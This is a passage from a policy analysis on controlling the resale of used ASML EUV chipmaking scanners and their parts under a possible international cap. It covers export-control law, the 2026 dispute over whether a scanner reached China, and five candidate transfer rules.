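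Accounts differ on how far the halt went. The Asia Business Daily describes an end to all sales of used equipment, but The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* mentions only sales to Chinese entities. Samsung said it follows American export rules, which neither confirms nor denies the report, and SK Hynix declined to comment. The traders would know whether machines had stopped arriving on the market, but they knew less about the companies' reasons.

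The Asia Business Daily refers to thousands of used machines, which the companies stored in warehouses because the machines were too valuable to scrap. If a cap banned resale, owners of unwanted EUV scanners would probably store them too, and the scanners could go back into production use when the rules changed.

Even a move between one company's own factories can require government permission. In August 2025 the United States revoked waivers that had let Samsung and SK Hynix bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants without a new licence each time, according to The Japan Times (2025).

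Nobody has published a count of the used scanners that reached Chinese buyers. The best direct evidence is a set of listings Reuters found on Alibaba's auction site, which show that auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Those machines may already have been in China, so the listings show an active market there but not how much equipment crosses the border.

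There is more evidence about parts. Fudzilla reports that Chinese plants have bought improved wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market to make their ASML immersion scanners more precise. China's most advanced home-made scanner also uses Zeiss projection lenses, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that is true, the lenses must have come from ASML's machines or stock, or through an intermediary.

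### The law on a used EUV scanner

Public figures don't show whether any chipmaker has resold an EUV scanner. ASML's total of 314 working machines doesn't separate out those that have changed owners, and the scanners that GlobalFoundries gave up could have been resold privately. ASML would know, because it has to help with any move.

Existing export controls apply to used EUV scanners as well as new ones. Most of them follow a list drawn up under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The lithography entry covers any scanner with a light source below 193 nm. It also covers any scanner with a calculated resolution of 45 nm or less, where

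resolution = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ NA

For a standard EUV scanner this gives about 14 nm, so the machine meets both tests. For the best immersion DUV scanners it gives 50 nm. They meet neither test, so the Netherlands had to add national controls for them. The entry also covers components specially designed for a listed machine, such as EUV mirrors, but not an ordinary pump or power supply inside one.

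The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation copies this entry into law and states that its list includes used goods, so anyone taking a used EUV scanner out of the EU needs a licence. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) reports the Dutch foreign ministry as saying that its controls rest on this regulation and on additional national measures. A general EU authorisation serves as the licence for most listed goods going to the United States, Japan and a few other close partners, so Intel could probably use it to send a scanner from its Irish plant to Oregon. A sale to Taiwan or South Korea would need a separate licence. A move within the EU normally needs none.

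American export controls still apply to a scanner after it is resold. They cover equipment in the United States, and foreign equipment if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Jacobs's *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* notes that ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source. The United States can also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* describes this rule as extending American controls to foreign products made using American technology. When Washington broadened the rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan but not from Taiwan or South Korea. American law may therefore apply more directly to a used scanner leaving Taiwan for China than to one leaving Japan.

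Japan and South Korea belong to Wassenaar and license exports of listed equipment under their own trade laws. Taiwan isn't a member, but it uses the EU's control list, and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the companies that exporters need permission to supply. Exporting a used EUV scanner from any of these places to a Chinese chipmaker would require a licence, which officials would almost certainly refuse.

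These laws would leave two large gaps in a cap. One is sales within a country. If Micron sold a scanner to Intel inside the United States, export officials would normally have no say because the machine would not cross a border. American rules can cover a change of user within a foreign country, but only if the machine falls under American jurisdiction and the new user needs a licence.

The other gap is that an investor could buy a chipmaker and gain control of its scanners without moving them. Governments can respond to such purchases with investment screening or emergency powers. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving operations to China. The Economist reports that China then blocked Nexperia's exports, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. A cap that required advance approval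 for changes of ownership would avoid some of these emergencies.

Export licensing also does not limit the number of scanners. Officials consider the destination, the user and the purpose, and a chipmaker in an allied country can keep buying scanners as long as it passes those tests. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, could help members unify their EUV controls, according to The Economist. To support a cap, the alliance would also need a shared register and a limit on the total.

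### Did an EUV scanner reach China?

In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's leaders to discuss the company's American investments and other subjects. In that meeting and others, he raised a concern that an EUV scanner might have reached China. ASML then began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June in a report that Hindustan Times ran as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*. ASML's shares fell by as much as 2.7 percent that day.

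The Economist reports that the document listed 314 working and 26 decommissioned scanners, none of them in China, and that ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of all 340. This is easy to believe for the working machines because they are monitored remotely. Decommissioned scanners presumably send no data, so ASML must rely on its records or on visits. A decommissioned machine would therefore be an easier target for a buyer looking for EUV parts.

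Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, made a narrower accusation than the one in Lutnick's meetings. They claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped components that could be used in EUV scanners to China, along with special equipment for transporting the scanners. They refused to show Bloomberg the evidence, citing its sensitivity, and wouldn't say whether they had seen any sign of a complete scanner. ASML denied both accusations, telling Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor "any component, module or equipment specially designed" for one.

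Liu reports that some in the industry ridiculed the idea that a machine of this size could go missing. The Economist found that many experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole scanner had been shipped, though some thought related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Silicon Canals similarly says that ASML's monitoring should catch a missing machine but might not catch a part that travels through another company.

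In Washington in late June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, defended Dutch enforcement. He told The Economist on 2 July that no investigation was under way. He said the government would act if there were something to investigate. ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none.

After July, the public argument moved to the MATCH Act, which concerns DUV scanners. Some people had suspected from the start that legal DUV trade was the real issue. The American officials who accused ASML also complained that it had rushed DUV scanners to China before new controls took effect, and that it was helping SwaySure, a Chinese chipmaker on an American blacklist, although American rules still allowed some foreign business with the company.

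Public evidence suggests it is very unlikely that China has a complete EUV scanner. Components may have leaked, but this is unproven. The dispute was hard to settle because ASML was both the accused and the only source of the count. Under a cap, inspectors with their own register could have visited the 26 decommissioned machines and compared the serial numbers of their optics with Zeiss's records. This would have tested the most serious claim within weeks, although it would not have ruled out every missing part.

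### Used parts in a Chinese prototype

The most detailed account of parts reaching China came from Reuters in December 2025, six months before the dispute. Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

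According to these sources, the prototype was possible because parts from older ASML machines were available. The project was salvaging components from those machines and buying others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. One of the two sources and a further source said the project also used export-restricted components from the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates were working out how to copy components of DUV and EUV machines. Cameras filmed each desk as they took parts apart, and those who successfully reassembled one received a bonus.

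If the graduates had parts from EUV machines, a supplier, a dealer or the owner of a retired machine could have provided them. That would be consistent with ASML's denial, which covers only what ASML itself shipped to China. Most of the Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, and ASML's older machines include thousands of DUV scanners, so the account doesn't establish that any particular EUV scanner lost parts.

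Jacobs, citing an analysis in Tom's Hardware, is more sceptical and calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. This account and Reuters' disagree on whether the machine produces light, but they agree that it hasn't made a chip and that optics are a major obstacle. Reuters' sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like Zeiss's. A country can buy substitutes for many missing parts, but these mirrors are harder to obtain, so the projection optics of a used EUV scanner are worth guarding more closely than anything else in it.

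### Why allow resale at all?

The main reason to allow resale is that a scanner can be worth more to one owner than to another. In an invented example, a scanner earns its owner €10 million a year because demand for that owner's chips has faded, but it could earn another chipmaker €35 million. Selling it would raise the value of its work by €25 million a year without adding a machine. If the cap allows no new deliveries, a new company could start using EUV only by buying a used scanner or a company that already has one.

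Legal resale also makes secret sales less attractive. Suppose that a secret buyer offers B for a scanner, the chance of being caught is q, the cost of being caught is F, and the owner could get L by legal means. The owner gains from the secret sale only if

B − q × F > L

For example, suppose a secret buyer offers €300 million for an idle scanner, and the owner has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing €500 million. The secret sale is then worth €50 million on average. That is more than the €10 million the owner could get for parts if the cap bans resale, but less than the €200 million another chipmaker would pay if resale is legal.

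The real value of F is far higher for a large chipmaker, because ASML could stop servicing all the chipmaker's other scanners. A bankrupt company has much less to lose, and its creditors want the highest price. A cap should therefore apply the same rules to banks and liquidators as to chipmakers, and name an approved buyer of last resort so that a seized scanner never goes to an open auction.

There is also a good argument against resale, which is that a buyer may put an idle machine back to work. If owners could restore and sell half of the 26 decommissioned scanners, the working fleet would grow by 13 machines, or about 4 percent. Negotiators can deal with this by counting, from the start, idle scanners that still have their projection optics. A sale could then raise chip output but not the number of scanners the cap allows.

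Resale could also concentrate capacity. TSMC probably owns about 176 of the 314 working scanners. If it bought 30 more from weaker rivals, its share would rise from 56 to 66 percent, and its customers would have fewer alternatives. If those scanners moved to Taiwan, more of the fleet would also be exposed to the same earthquake or war.

Finally, parts could be diverted during any move, because engineers have to divide the scanner into modules, pack them and reassemble them at the new site. A missing set of optics would be obvious when the machine failed to print, but a buyer who already had spares might not report a missing sensor or circuit board.

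### Five possible rules

Any cap would have to ban sales to countries outside the agreement and not count such a sale as a retirement. Otherwise an owner could sell a working scanner to such a country and claim the right to install a new one. For transfers between members, the main options compare as follows.

| Rule | Number of working scanners | Location of capacity | Competition | Ease of checking |
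|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on transfers | Falls slightly faster | Frozen | Protects existing owners | Very easy |
| Prior notice and approval | Idle machines may return | Approvers decide | Depends on the approvers | Fairly easy |
| Sale only to ASML | Idle machines may return | ASML decides, unless regulated | ASML controls the price | Easy, but relies on ASML |
| Free trade among members | Most idle machines return | Goes to the highest bidder | Favours the richest chipmakers | Harder, with frequent moves |
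| National ceilings | Idle machines may return | Stays within agreed limits | Open within countries, restricted between them | Easy to count by country |

A **ban** on transfers has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty, which forbade its members from giving or selling a warship to any foreign navy that might use it as one. Navies could accept this because they seldom needed to buy each other's old battleships, but a similar ban would do chipmakers much more harm. A scanner in a closed factory would go unused, and if the ban also covered moves within a company, TSMC could not take undamaged scanners out of a plant that an earthquake had wrecked. Companies could also avoid a ban on selling scanners by buying whole factories. The ban's great advantage is that inspectors could treat any scanner found somewhere new as a violation without examining why it was moved.

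**Prior approval** is the option closest to existing practice, since exporters already apply for licences. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, Samsung would need Beijing's consent to sell a scanner to Intel, and Washington's to sell one to a Chinese company. Either government could use its veto to hold back a competitor. Narrow grounds for refusal and a deadline of perhaps 60 days would reduce this risk. The requirement should also cover domestic sales and changes in a factory's ownership, which export licensing often misses.

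**Sale only to ASML** would be simple to supervise, because ASML has to help move every scanner. It could also inspect and repair the machine between owners. But as the only buyer, ASML could pay far less than the next owner would. In the example above, the scanner is worth about €61 million to an owner earning €10 million a year for ten years at 10 percent interest, and about €215 million to the other chipmaker. ASML could buy it for €70 million and resell it for €200 million. A fixed fee would prevent this, but ASML would still influence which of its customers could expand. Inspectors would also depend heavily on a company that profits from each transfer.

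**Free trade** within a fixed total would do the most to move scanners to where they earn the most, and it is reasonable if the only aim is to limit the world's chip output. But if members also worry, as Scher and colleagues do, that one of them might later withdraw, free trade is a poor choice because that country could buy scanners openly and legally for years beforehand.

**National ceilings** deal with that worry directly. If each ceiling equalled the country's present number of scanners, no country could import one until it had lost one. Negotiators could instead set ceilings 10 percent above present numbers, so that a country with 40 scanners could host 44. The ceilings would then add up to about 345, while the fleet stayed at 314 or fewer. Scanners could move between countries, but no country could gain many without a new negotiation. Competition authorities would still have to watch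 for one company buying every scanner in a country, which the ceilings would not prevent.

Ceilings would also force negotiators to deal with China's lack of EUV scanners, since a ceiling based on present numbers would hold it at zero. China would have little reason to lead such an agreement, and the United States would be very reluctant to offer a higher ceiling. Free trade in used scanners would only postpone the dispute until China first bid for one, and an approval rule would postpone it until the first veto. The dispute might be easier to settle if China were guaranteed a supply of chips instead of scanners, though it would then depend on factories abroad.

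Ceilings and prior approval would work best together. The ceilings would set in advance how much capacity each country may have, so the approvers would only have to check that the receiving country has room under its ceiling, that the machine is the one on the register and that the new site is open to inspection. A move between two plants of the same company in one country could require only notice. ASML could carry out the move, while inspectors sealed the optics at the old site and unsealed them at the new one.

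### Parts are harder to track than machines

Owners could easily avoid a rule that covered only whole scanners if they were free to sell the parts separately. But tracking every part is impossible. Each EUV scanner has more than 100,000 parts, so the 340 that have been put to use contain at least 34 million, many of them ordinary bolts, cables and valves.

The rules for used scanner parts should depend on how hard a part is to replace and how much it would help someone build an undeclared scanner. Projection optics should need the same approval as a complete machine, and a set should count towards a country's ceiling wherever it is. Wafer stages and light sources could move between registered owners if both owners reported the serial numbers. Pumps, robots and standard electronics need no special rule under the cap, although export controls may still apply to some of them.

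Used collectors and droplet generators need a different approach because owners replace them often. ASML could require owners to return an old part for each new one, with an allowance for spares and accidents. Owners would lose little, since ASML can reuse many returned parts, and worn parts would not accumulate in warehouses where dealers might find them. The same rule could cover circuit boards designed specifically for EUV machines.

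Independent dealers should not be allowed to break up EUV scanners without supervision. Once a dealer lists the parts separately, later buyers don't need to know which machine they came from, and an intermediary can combine purchases from several sellers. A cap on EUV scanners would not cover the much larger trade in older DUV machines, so builders could still get parts from them. Closing that gap would require controls on thousands of scanners, many of them already in China, so members would probably do better to concentrate on the few EUV modules that a builder cannot find in a DUV machine.
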